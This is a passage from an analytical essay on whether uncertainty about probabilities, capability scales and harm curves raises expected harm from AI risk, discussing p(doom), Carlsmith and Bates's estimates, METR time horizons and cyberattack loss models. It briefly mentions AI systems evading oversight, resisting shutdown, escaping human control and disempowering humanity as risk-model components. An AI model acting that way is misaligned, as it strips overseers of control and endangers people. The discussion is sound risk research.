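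These results change the shape of the harm function. If the population never recovers, and killing half of humanity also halves every future generation, harm rises in proportion to the share of people killed, even when it includes the whole future. If the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one, killing half of humanity destroys more than half of the future. The certain death of half of humanity is then worse than even odds that no one or everyone dies, so uncertainty lowers expected harm.

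According to Alexandrie's summary of a 2025 version, none of the models Alexandrie and Eden considered implies recovery if a disaster destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion. But the loss stays proportional only if nothing pushes the population back towards its old size over the following thousands or millions of years, and Alexandrie and Eden advise considerable caution about their estimates. Even a partial recovery would make extinction disproportionately bad, though by less than Parfit supposed.

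## Uncertain probabilities and all-or-nothing outcomes

Many arguments about AI are disagreements over the probability of a single event, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. They leave out the outcomes between safety and extinction.

### Why a disputed probability adds no premium

Let *H* be the harm if the event happens and *p* its probability. If nothing else does harm, expected harm is *p* × *H*, which is a straight line in *p*. When *p* is itself uncertain, its average takes its place:

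expected harm = E[*p*] × *H*

A known 10% chance of disaster and an even split between 0% and 20% therefore give the same expected harm, a tenth of *H*. For example, if a blindfolded player draws one ball from a bag of ten, and drawing the only red ball causes a disaster, the chance of disaster is 10%. If a coin toss instead decides whether the bag holds no red balls or two, the chance is 0% after heads and 20% after tails, which is still 10% overall.

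The uncertainty premium on *p* remains zero however large *H* is, even if extinction is a million times worse than any other disaster. People who work on AI often state their own *p*, called p(doom), and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes such figures as gut feeling. That vagueness is a reason to doubt the figures, but not to expect more harm than the average figure implies.

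Doubt about a very small probability often raises the average, because the probability can rise much further than it can fall. Suppose somebody puts the risk at 0.1%, then gives a one-in-ten chance to an argument that it is really 10%. The average becomes about 1.1%, eleven times as high. The blog post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues similarly that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. That may well be right, but the argument concerns the mean probability.

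### Disagreement among climate experts

Lewandowsky and colleagues extended their climate argument to cases where experts disagree. They imagined that each expert has a distribution for climate sensitivity, which gives a probability that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 4°C of warming. For their three hypothetical experts, these probabilities are about 8%, 5% and 32%. They modeled a population of experts with a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. They kept the average probability at 0.2, raised the standard deviation from 0.062 to 0.163, and concluded that more disagreement makes greater risks of crossing the 4°C threshold more likely.

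The conclusion is true as worded, but it is about the chance that the risk is large. The table, calculated from their distributions, shows what changes and what stays the same.

| | Least disagreement | Most disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk of more than 4°C | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that the risk is above 40% | 0.3% | 13% |
| Chance that the risk is above 10% | 96% | 66% |

If crossing 4°C does a fixed amount of damage, expected damage is the same in both columns. A government might still care about the lower rows if it had set a maximum tolerable risk, an approach that Lewandowsky and colleagues discuss in a companion article. The effect of disagreement would then depend on the limit, because disagreement makes the risk more likely to exceed 40% but less likely to exceed 10%.

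They also tried the idea on a real survey of climate experts, one of whom had given a very low estimate of sensitivity with great confidence. Removing this outlier reduced disagreement and tended to make extreme risks of crossing the threshold less likely. But because the outlier saw almost no danger, removing them also raised the average risk among the remaining experts. Expected damage from crossing the threshold would therefore have risen, even though the measure they reported tended to fall.

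Disagreement can raise expected damage if the experts disagree about the warming itself. If half of them are sure of 2°C and half are sure of 4°C, a planner who trusts both halves equally faces Annan's even odds and the ordinary premium, which arises because damage is convex in temperature. Disagreement about the probability of crossing a threshold adds no such premium, because expected damage is linear in that probability.

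### Aversion to ambiguity

Many people feel that a disputed 10% risk is worse than a settled one. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns of red and black balls, one with equal numbers of each and the other with an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins, though they have no reason to think either colour is more common in the second. Economists call this ambiguity aversion.

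One way to represent an aversion to uncertain probabilities is to apply a convex function to the probability itself. If someone's concern grows with the square of *p*, a risk that is equally likely to be 0% or 20% troubles them as much as a known risk of about 14%. Uncertainty again adds a premium, but the premium now comes from a preference for known probabilities over uncertain ones. The expected number of deaths hasn't changed, and anyone who doesn't share that preference has no reason to accept the premium.

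Ambiguity aversion does not always favour caution about AI, either. Delay also carries risks, such as a pandemic that a more advanced AI system could have helped to stop, and nobody knows their probabilities precisely. An ambiguity-averse planner therefore has to penalise both delaying and proceeding, and either penalty could be larger.

### The value of learning

Another reply is that when a probability is disputed, the planner may be able to learn more before deciding. Suppose the disaster would do 100 units of harm, and a precaution that eliminates the risk costs 12. If the risk is known to be 10%, expected harm is 10 and the precaution isn't worth buying. If the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 20%, and nobody can learn which, the calculation is the same. But if a study can settle the question first, the planner buys the precaution only when the risk turns out to be 20%. The expected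 cost is then half of 12, or 6.

So the planner is better off with the disputed risk than with the settled one. When a precaution is available, the expected loss at a known probability *p* is the smaller of 100 × *p* and 12. This function rises and then goes flat, so it is concave, and a spread in *p* lowers its average. That is a good reason to fund research, provided the answer arrives before the disaster and while the precaution still works, but it doesn't show that ignorance itself raises expected harm.

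### A threshold beyond which catastrophe follows

We may instead be uncertain about an underlying quantity, with catastrophe certain once it passes some threshold. Suppose AI systems can escape human control if their capability exceeds 10 on some scale, and do no harm below that. The harm function is then a single step, which is neither convex nor concave, so a mean-preserving spread can raise or lower expected harm.

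If capability has a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the probability of catastrophe is

*P* = Φ((*μ* − 10)/*σ*)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only the distance from the mean to the threshold matters, measured in standard deviations, and a larger *σ* shrinks it.

| Mean capability | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 4 | Standard deviation 16 |
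|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.3% | 31% | 45% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 | 98% | 69% | 55% |

Uncertainty about capability should alarm someone who expects capability to stop short of the threshold, because it makes a small risk much larger, but it should reassure someone who expects capability to pass the threshold. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies has the same effect, because only the gap between capability and the threshold matters.

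In the 2014 climate simulation, more spread likewise made warming above 5°C more likely and warming above 2°C less likely.

For today's AI systems, the optimist's row seems to apply. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that they can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios also lists what they would have to do much better to cause this, including planning on their own over long periods, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut them down. If that conclusion is correct, uncertainty about how far they are from the threshold adds to the risk. People disagree about which row applies to systems several years from now.

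With a normal distribution, more uncertainty moves the risk towards 50% because the distribution is symmetric. Other spreads can push the risk past 50%. Suppose capability is certain to be 8, and reaching 10 is enough for catastrophe. Replacing the 8 with an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of 0 raises the risk from zero to 80%. Then replacing the 10 with even odds of 0 or 20 lowers the risk to 40%. Both changes keep the mean at 8.

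### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

The table helps clarify the disagreement between Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. Alexander calls Cowen's reasoning the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. In the threshold model, inferring safety from ignorance is wrong for anyone who starts with a low estimate of the risk. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and then admits to knowing very little about capability should raise that estimate.

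But an appeal to ignorance is a sound objection to somebody who is nearly sure of doom. Cowen made this objection to people who argue themselves into existential risk step by step, under an illusion of predictability. In the table, more uncertainty lowers a 98% estimate to 69% or 55%, which is still a very high risk. If Alexander's own 33% came from the threshold model with a normal distribution, doubling the standard deviation would raise it to 41%.

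Alexander recommends 50% for a statement about which one knows nothing, such as "are bloxors greeblic?" The threshold model approaches the same number for a different reason, but neither reason makes 50% a safe default for AI. Alexander rejects listing a hundred possible futures, counting extinction as one of them and concluding that its chance is 1%, because the futures on such a list aren't equally specific or equally likely. The same objection applies to a list of two futures, "AI kills everyone" and "AI does not kill everyone," which need not be equally likely either.

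Past cases don't settle the probability either. As Alexander points out, no major invention since the start of agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a rate near 0%. But whenever a more intelligent human species has arisen, it has replaced its predecessor, which suggests a rate near 100%. Someone who can't choose between the two comparisons and weights them equally gets 50%. Because expected harm is linear in the probability, uncertainty about the probability affects it only through this average, which depends on the weights chosen.

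### A constant but unknown yearly hazard

Some estimates give a risk per year. If the chance of catastrophe is *h* in each year, and the years are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

Over more than one year, the total risk is concave in the yearly hazard *h*. Each further increase in *h* adds less to the total, because more of the extra disasters would come after humanity had already been lost. Uncertainty about a constant hazard therefore lowers the total risk.

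| Period | Hazard of 1% a year for certain | Even odds of 0% or 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 1% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 years | 63% | 43% |
| 500 years | 99% | 50% |

Over a single year, the risk is linear in the hazard, so the columns match. Over ten years, they barely differ. Over a century, uncertainty reduces the risk by almost a third. By five centuries, the risk in the second column has levelled off at the probability that the hazard isn't zero.

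The result requires the hazard to be the same every year. If a new coin toss decided each January whether that year's hazard was 0% or 2%, each year would carry a 1% risk whatever had happened before, and the total over a century would again be 63%. A constant hazard lowers the total because the dangerous years all fall in the same possible world, where most of them would, on average, come after the catastrophe. With a constant hazard, a century without catastrophe also raises the probability that the hazard was zero all along from 50% to 88%.

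The expected length of the future changes even more. With a constant yearly hazard of *h*, the average wait for a catastrophe is 1/*h* years, which is a convex function of *h*. The average wait is 100 years if the hazard is 1%, but 133 years if the hazard is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. Because a longer wait is a benefit, convexity here means that uncertainty improves the expected outcome. This calculation assumes a constant hazard, but the yearly hazard from AI could rise as systems become more capable, or fall as people learn to control them.

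### Estimates with several steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith produced the best-known multi-step estimate of AI risk. His 2021 report divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities. The result was about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses his report as its main example and urges people to put explicit distributions on such probabilities.

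Alex Bates did so in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), using a survey of 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk. Of these, 14 called themselves at least marginally expert. The questions adapted Carlsmith's steps to a world where someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | All respondents | Self-described experts |
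|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
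| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking a respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplying the answers together. Just over half of the forecasts were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates gave 1.6% as the headline figure and argued that people who worry about AI had been overestimating the danger because they ignored the spread in their own probabilities.

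The essay explains the fall with a simplified chain of six steps at 60% each, which multiply to about 5%. If one step is really 10%, the product drops below 1%, and raising a later step to 100% doesn't bring it back to 5%. Bates concluded that high and low draws do not cancel out.

The mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means, so uncertainty about one factor doesn't change the expected product if that factor's mean stays the same. Six steps at 60% each give a product of 4.7%. If the sixth is instead equally likely to be 20% or 100%, the product is either 1.6% or 7.8%, which still averages 4.7%. Spreading a factor's possible values around the same mean does lower the geometric mean of the product, and usually the median, because a few large products balance many small ones.

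The next table applies this to all six steps, letting each be 30% or 90% instead of a certain 60%.

| Six steps averaging 60% | Mean risk | What the distribution looks like |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 4.7% | Always 4.7% |
| Steps vary independently | 4.7% | Median 2.0% |
| Steps are all low or all high together | 26.6% | Even odds of 0.07% or 53% |

The last row shows the effect of positive correlation. For two uncertain probabilities *p* and *q*, the rule is

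E[*p* × *q*] = E[*p*] × E[*q*] + Cov(*p*, *q*)

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the two tend to be high together. Uncertainty then raises expected harm, although expected harm is still linear in the final probability. The yearly hazard works by the same rule with the sign of the result reversed. Surviving a century means surviving every year, so survival is the product, and a shared unknown hazard raises the average chance of survival.

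### The replies to Bates

Ross Rheingans-Yoo, a commenter who worked at the foundation behind the original contest but had no part in judging it, objected to the headline figure of 1.6%. Bates had converted each artificial forecast to odds (the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) and taken the geometric mean. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%.

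Rheingans-Yoo used a bet to show the difference between averaging probabilities and taking the geometric mean of the odds. The player wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. The mean is 25%, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds implies a chance of about 9%, so a player who relied on it would turn down a bet that is profitable on average.

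The drop from 18.7% to 9.65% isn't an effect of uncertainty either, because the survey table's averages are also geometric means of odds, which come out high when answers are close to 100%. Bates gives the example of three people who answer 50%, 99% and 99.99%. Their ordinary average is 83%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 99%. When Bates multiplied the ordinary averages for the six steps, the product was 9.74%, almost exactly the mean of the simulation. Independent spread had left the mean unchanged, as the product rule requires.

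The simulation's independent sampling of each step affected the result more. Somebody who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about the others, and drawing each step's estimate from a different person removes that correlation. One commenter imagined a forecaster who gives each of six steps a 10% probability and another who gives each step 99%. Their overall risk estimates are one in a million and 94%, so a person who trusts them equally should put the risk at 47%. Picking one of the two forecasters at random for each step lowers the mean to 2.6%.

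Bates had published a table of correlations and thought them too weak to matter much. Another commenter proposed a direct test, which was to multiply each respondent's own six answers. This gave a mean of 17.3%, nearly double the average risk calculated by assuming independence. Bates accepted that this assumption might be lowering the result by about half, but thought this tolerable in an estimate uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

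In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, gave the essay a third prize of $25,000. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. In comments on the announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that the headline figure should have been 9.7%, and Ted Sanders questioned the essay's central comparison. Bates had borrowed the method from Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, who used it in 2018 to explain why we see no alien civilisations. They needed the chance that there are none, rather than the expected number. If civilisations arise independently and the expected number is *N*, the chance of none is *e* to the power −*N*. That function is convex, so uncertainty about *N* raises the chance of none. Bates's calculation already ends in a probability,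 so there is no further nonlinear function to apply.

In the same discussion, Jaime Sevilla agreed that assuming independence was the main fault but defended the geometric mean of odds. He said it has been the most accurate way to pool several people's forecasts in tests on complex events. He would have applied it to the respondents' totals, which gives about 2.3%. Rheingans-Yoo also thought it reasonable for pooling forecasts and objected only to using it instead of the mean when choosing how to act.

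If Sevilla is right about pooling, disagreement among experts affects the combined estimate, and it lowers that estimate when the risk is small. In Lewandowsky and colleagues' example, Sevilla's rule gives a risk of about 19% when the experts disagree least and 14% when they disagree most, although their average answer is 20% in both cases. It is hard to test whether the rule suits AI risk, because people have scored it on forecasts of events whose outcomes are already known.

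Other commenters doubted the six steps. A chain describes one route to disaster, and someone who sees several routes will get a higher total. Uncertainty shared between routes, unlike uncertainty shared between steps, lowers that total, as it does with the yearly hazard, because routes that are dangerous in the same possible worlds partly duplicate each other. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a related model, in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and catastrophe. Grossi argues that for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relations between the layers make catastrophe more probable than it first seems. Positive correlation would have that effect, because if whatever defeats one layer also tends to defeat the next, the chance that all of them fail exceeds the product of their separate chances.

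Bates drew the practical lesson that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and this holds however the dispute over averages is resolved. The second lesson, that funders should plan separately for a safe world and a dangerous one, depends on what makes the two worlds different. Rheingans-Yoo pointed out that a 10% risk can be split into even odds of 9.9% or 10.1%, even odds of 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and a nine-in-ten chance of 0.1%. If nothing people do can change which world they are in, safety work looks nearly useless under the last split, because the risk is close to settled either way. But if the dangerous world is one where anybody can build AGI, including groups with no safety staff, and the safe world is one where only well-resourced developers can, policy might move humanity from the dangerous world to the safe one. Safety work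 would then be more valuable under the last split than under either of the others.

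## Why curvature depends on how capability is measured

Changing the scale used to measure capability can turn a smooth convex harm function into a linear or concave one. If a harm function jumps at a threshold, however, it still jumps at the corresponding point on the new scale.

### Degrees and parts per million

Each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually adds about the same amount of warming, so the eventual warming follows the logarithm of the concentration:

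*T* = *S* × log₂(*C*/280)

Here *S* is the climate sensitivity, *C* is the concentration in parts per million (ppm), and 280 ppm is roughly the pre-industrial level. If damage is proportional to the square of the warming, then for some constant *k*

damage = *k* × [ln(*C*/280)]²

and the curvature with respect to concentration is

2*k* × [1 − ln(*C*/280)] ÷ *C*²

The second derivative is positive only while *C* is below *e* times 280, or about 760 ppm. The sensitivity changes *k* but not this threshold. Quadratic damages are therefore convex in concentration below the threshold and concave above it, even though they are convex in temperature everywhere.

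Suppose the sensitivity is 3°C and damages follow Annan's function. A concentration known to be 1,000 ppm leads to 5.5°C of warming and costs 8.6% of GDP. If the concentration is equally likely to be 600 or 1,400 ppm, the expected cost is 8.4%, so uncertainty about the concentration slightly lowers expected damage. But the average warming in those two cases is 5.1°C, and warming known to be 5.1°C would cost only 7.5%. Measured in degrees, uncertainty therefore raises expected damage by almost one percentage point. Both calculations are correct, because they compare the same expected damage with different certain outcomes.

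### How to straighten any curve

Any continuous harm function that always rises becomes a straight line if its input is measured by the harm it causes. For example, scientists could report 0.284 times the square of warming in degrees, instead of the degrees themselves. Each level of warming would still have its own number, and hotter worlds would have higher numbers, but Annan's damages would rise in a straight line and the uncertainty premium would be zero. If scientists reported the fourth power of warming, the same damages would be concave.

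Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change whether a damage function is convex, because it only shifts the scale and stretches it evenly. Convexity can change only when the new scale stretches some parts more than others. Even then, the expected harm from a given distribution of outcomes stays the same, but the average can correspond to a different outcome, which changes which distributions count as mean-preserving spreads of others. The claim that uncertainty raises expected harm is therefore informative only if there is a reason, independent of the harm, to hold the mean fixed on one particular scale.

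Degrees have a basis in physics that doesn't depend on their economic effects. Warming a litre of water from 10°C to 11°C takes about as much heat as warming it from 20°C to 21°C. But physics doesn't always justify holding the mean fixed in degrees as uncertainty grows. Scientists often calculate climate sensitivity as about 1.2°C divided by 1 − *f*, where *f* is the strength of the feedbacks that amplify warming. If *f* is 0.6, the sensitivity is 3°C. If *f* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7, the sensitivity is equally likely to be 2.4°C or 4°C, with a mean of 3.2°C. Symmetric uncertainty about the feedbacks therefore raises the mean sensitivity as well as widening its range.

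### Compute, test scores and Epoch AI's index

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of "better", the way one more degree always means the same amount of hotter.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is easy to compare and has a true zero, but it is only one input to capability. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", the algorithmic improvements that get more out of each calculation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a training run of a given size produces a model that would have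 needed about 36 times as much compute two years earlier, so a harm function based on compute soon goes out of date.

Scores on benchmarks, standard tests for AI models, have a floor and a ceiling. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, no model can legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Models have kept improving since they reached that ceiling, so the harm they could do may rise while their scores stay flat.

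Because a score can't exceed 100%, harm can look convex in the score even when it is linear in capability. Suppose five equal gains in capability raise a score from 12% to 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%, following a standard S-shaped curve. If each gain adds one unit of harm, the fourth unit comes with a 15-point rise in the score and the fifth with a rise of only 7 points. Harm is therefore convex in the score above 50% and concave below it.

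The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. The method, by Ho and colleagues, gives each model a capability *c* and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a slope *a*, and assumes that

score = *σ*(*a* × (*c* − *d*))

where *σ* is the S-shaped logistic curve. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores can't determine the zero point or the size of the unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those choices are as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

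The choice of curve matters because it determines how much capability separates one score from another. The essay on the y-axis points out that other curves fit the scores about as well. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the scores reveal the order of the models but not the distances between them, and without distances there is no fact about whether harm is convex. Choosing one common curve is a fairly minor problem, according to the essay, since the index looks much the same if each model's rank replaces its value. A bigger problem, according to the essay, is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so a steady rise in the index may partly reflect the tests.

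Estimates of how much progress has sped up depend on the same distances, and they vary widely. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on the company's own version of the index. Other choices of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

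### Hours or doublings

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a human. It is the length of task that a model completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50%. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon.

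Suppose forecasters expect next year's systems to have a horizon of 10 hours, then become less certain and give even odds to 5 and 20 hours. The average logarithm of the horizon stays the same, because one outcome is half of 10 and the other is double. The average on Epoch AI's index also stays the same if 5 points still equal one doubling. But the average horizon rises to 12.5 hours. The table shows expected harm for four harm functions, with the harm at 10 hours set to 100.

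| Harm is proportional to | 10 hours for certain | Even odds of 5 or 20 hours | 12.5 hours for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the hours | 100 | 213 | 156 |
| Hours | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| Square root of the hours | 100 | 106 | 112 |
| Logarithm of the hours | 100 | 100 | 110 |

Holding the average number of doublings fixed means comparing the gamble with a certain 10 hours, while holding the average hours fixed means comparing it with a certain 12.5. If harm rises with the square of the hours, uncertainty raises expected harm in both comparisons. If harm rises with the square root of the hours, uncertainty raises expected harm compared with a certain 10 hours but lowers it compared with a certain 12.5.

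Convexity is much easier to satisfy when capability is measured in doublings of hours rather than in hours. If harm is proportional to any positive power of the hours, however small, each doubling multiplies harm by the same factor and so adds more harm than the doubling before.

Harm aside, one reason to measure the horizon in doublings is that it has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every five months by Ho and colleagues' estimate. A forecaster could therefore be one doubling too high about as easily as one too low. But the errors may not be symmetric even in doublings. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, note strong disagreement about how far the trend will outpace an exponential as developers use more compute and better algorithms.

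They also doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to an AI so good at coding that a leading developer would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. If none does, even a tiny chance of such a system makes the average horizon infinite, so nobody can hold that average fixed.

Hours are a poor measure of capability for another reason. If each additional hour represented the same gain in capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it, according to a calculation in the essay on the y-axis.

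### The perplexity proposal

Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has a firmer theoretical basis. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use it to compare models (Pachocki, 2026). Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and on the same text, equal reductions in loss save equal numbers of bits. This gives loss a basis in information theory, somewhat as temperature has one in physics.

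Equal savings in bits need not have equal consequences, though. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on this scale. Without such predictions, nobody can draw the harm function in advance.

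Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), calling loss an excellent research tool but listing three drawbacks of basing a limit on it. First, loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

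GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 on the capability index, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Loss and the index rank these models differently, so no formula can convert loss into the index, whereas one can convert hours into doublings because both put models in the same order. If the harm a finished model can do depends on both stages of training, it isn't a function of loss, convex or otherwise.

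The other two drawbacks Kaplan raised concern how developers would respond to a limit. They could change their training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Either response would change how much harm goes with a given loss, so a harm curve that was accurate before the limit might be wrong after it. Pachocki had proposed using loss alongside other measurements, and Kaplan suggested three: capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

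Companies' loss curves are also hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of the curves (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Even the shape may be unreliable. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact of measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* called this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI had tested its models on only a small amount of text.

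### A forecast that moved

Even if everyone agreed on a scale, new evidence could move the mean. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. In August 2026, its most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Their main reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing.

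The centre of the forecast moved by at least a year, so the update was not a mean-preserving spread. It raised both the capability expected in 2027 and the expected harm, as long as harm rises with capability at all. The group's methods still gave central estimates ranging from early 2027 to mid-2028, and the theorem applies only to this remaining uncertainty.

### Scales tied to consequences

One defence of the argument is that some scales count consequences directly. The essay on the y-axis accepts that games come close, because being good at chess is almost the same as winning at chess. But even a scale with a clear meaning can have two natural versions that give different answers. In the model behind chess ratings, each player has a strength, and doubling it doubles the odds of winning. Suppose the same model applies to attackers who use AI against defenders. If the defender's strength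 is 1 and the attacker's is *s*, the attack succeeds with probability *s* ÷ (*s* + 1), which is concave in *s*. An attacker whose strength is known to be 1.25 has a 56% chance of success. If the strength is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the average is still 1.25 but the chance falls to 50%, so uncertainty makes success less likely. Chess ratings, however, use the logarithm of strength. On that scale the average of 0.5 and 2 is a strength of 1, which also gives 50%, so uncertainty has no effect.

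The number of people harmed per attempted attack is a better measure of capability, because its average is easy to interpret. But if harm is defined as the number of people harmed, it increases linearly with this measure, so any convexity has to come from some other fact about the world.

Limited hospital capacity could be such a fact. Suppose a region's hospitals can treat 1,000 casualties, of whom 1% die, and 10% of any further casualties die. An attack certain to injure 1,000 people then kills 10. With even odds of 500 or 1,500 injuries, the attack kills either 5 or 60, an average of 32.5. A critic could still straighten this curve by rescaling the number of injuries, but the average held fixed would then no longer be the average number of people injured.

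## Whether harm accelerates as AI becomes more capable

Even on an agreed scale of capability, harm could accelerate as capability rises, level off, accelerate and then level off (an S-shape), or peak and then decline as defenders catch up. Only the first curve is convex throughout. Nobody has measured the actual curve, so the evidence comes from philosophical arguments, economic models, expert estimates and a few experiments, most of them on hacking.

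### Getting worse and accelerating

*AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) assumes that failures of more powerful AI systems do more damage. It describes a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk. The chalk would only let her fall from higher up, so a decent bystander should refuse to give it to her. By analogy, if AI systems are certain to fail at some point, safety measures that postpone the first failure make it worse, because the system will be more powerful by then. The paper presents this argument as a puzzle for people who favour safety work.

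Their premise requires harm to rise with power, but not to accelerate. If failures at power levels 1, 2 and 3 do 10, 15 and 17 units of damage, each is worse than the one before, but the increase shrinks from 5 to 2, so the harm function is concave. For the climber, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, damage stops rising once the height is enough to kill her. They doubt that harm from AI has such a ceiling, since a system might do something worse than kill everyone. But harm could rise without limit and still never accelerate, as a logarithm does.

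Curvature in the damage function can even undermine the argument. To allow for uncertainty, the argument relies on the assumption that the action with the higher expected fall also has the higher expected damage. Suppose damage is the square of the height in metres. Without chalk, the climber is equally likely to fall from 2 or 10 metres. With chalk, she is certain to fall from 7 metres. Chalk raises the expected height from 6 to 7 metres but lowers the expected damage from 52 to 49. The assumption holds for every possible pair of actions only if damage rises in a straight line with height.

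Their reply to optimists contains a better argument for acceleration. They say that near-perfect safety needs ever finer control, whereas causing damage needs no precision. The argument depends on safeguards having diminishing returns. If the damage a system could do rises linearly with capability, while each further step in capability adds less to the damage that safeguards prevent, then the damage that gets through accelerates.

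### Estimated losses from cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt to connect AI capability with harm is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack and estimated the yearly economic damage from each at three levels of AI:

- a baseline, where AI gives attackers no significant help;
- the best AI of late 2025, which could solve 55% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark, Cybench, and 12.5% on a harder one, BountyBench;
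- a hypothetical AI that solves the hardest tasks on both, which they call saturation.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected loss with late-2025 AI, compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Invoice fraud by email | Higher, with the largest increase |
| One to three criminals | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Flooding a company's servers with traffic | Higher |
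| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
| State hackers | Sabotage of a regional power company | Higher |
| State hackers | Sabotage of a large power company | Higher |
| Elite state unit | Espionage against a weapons maker | Lower |

At saturation, expected losses were higher than with late-2025 AI.

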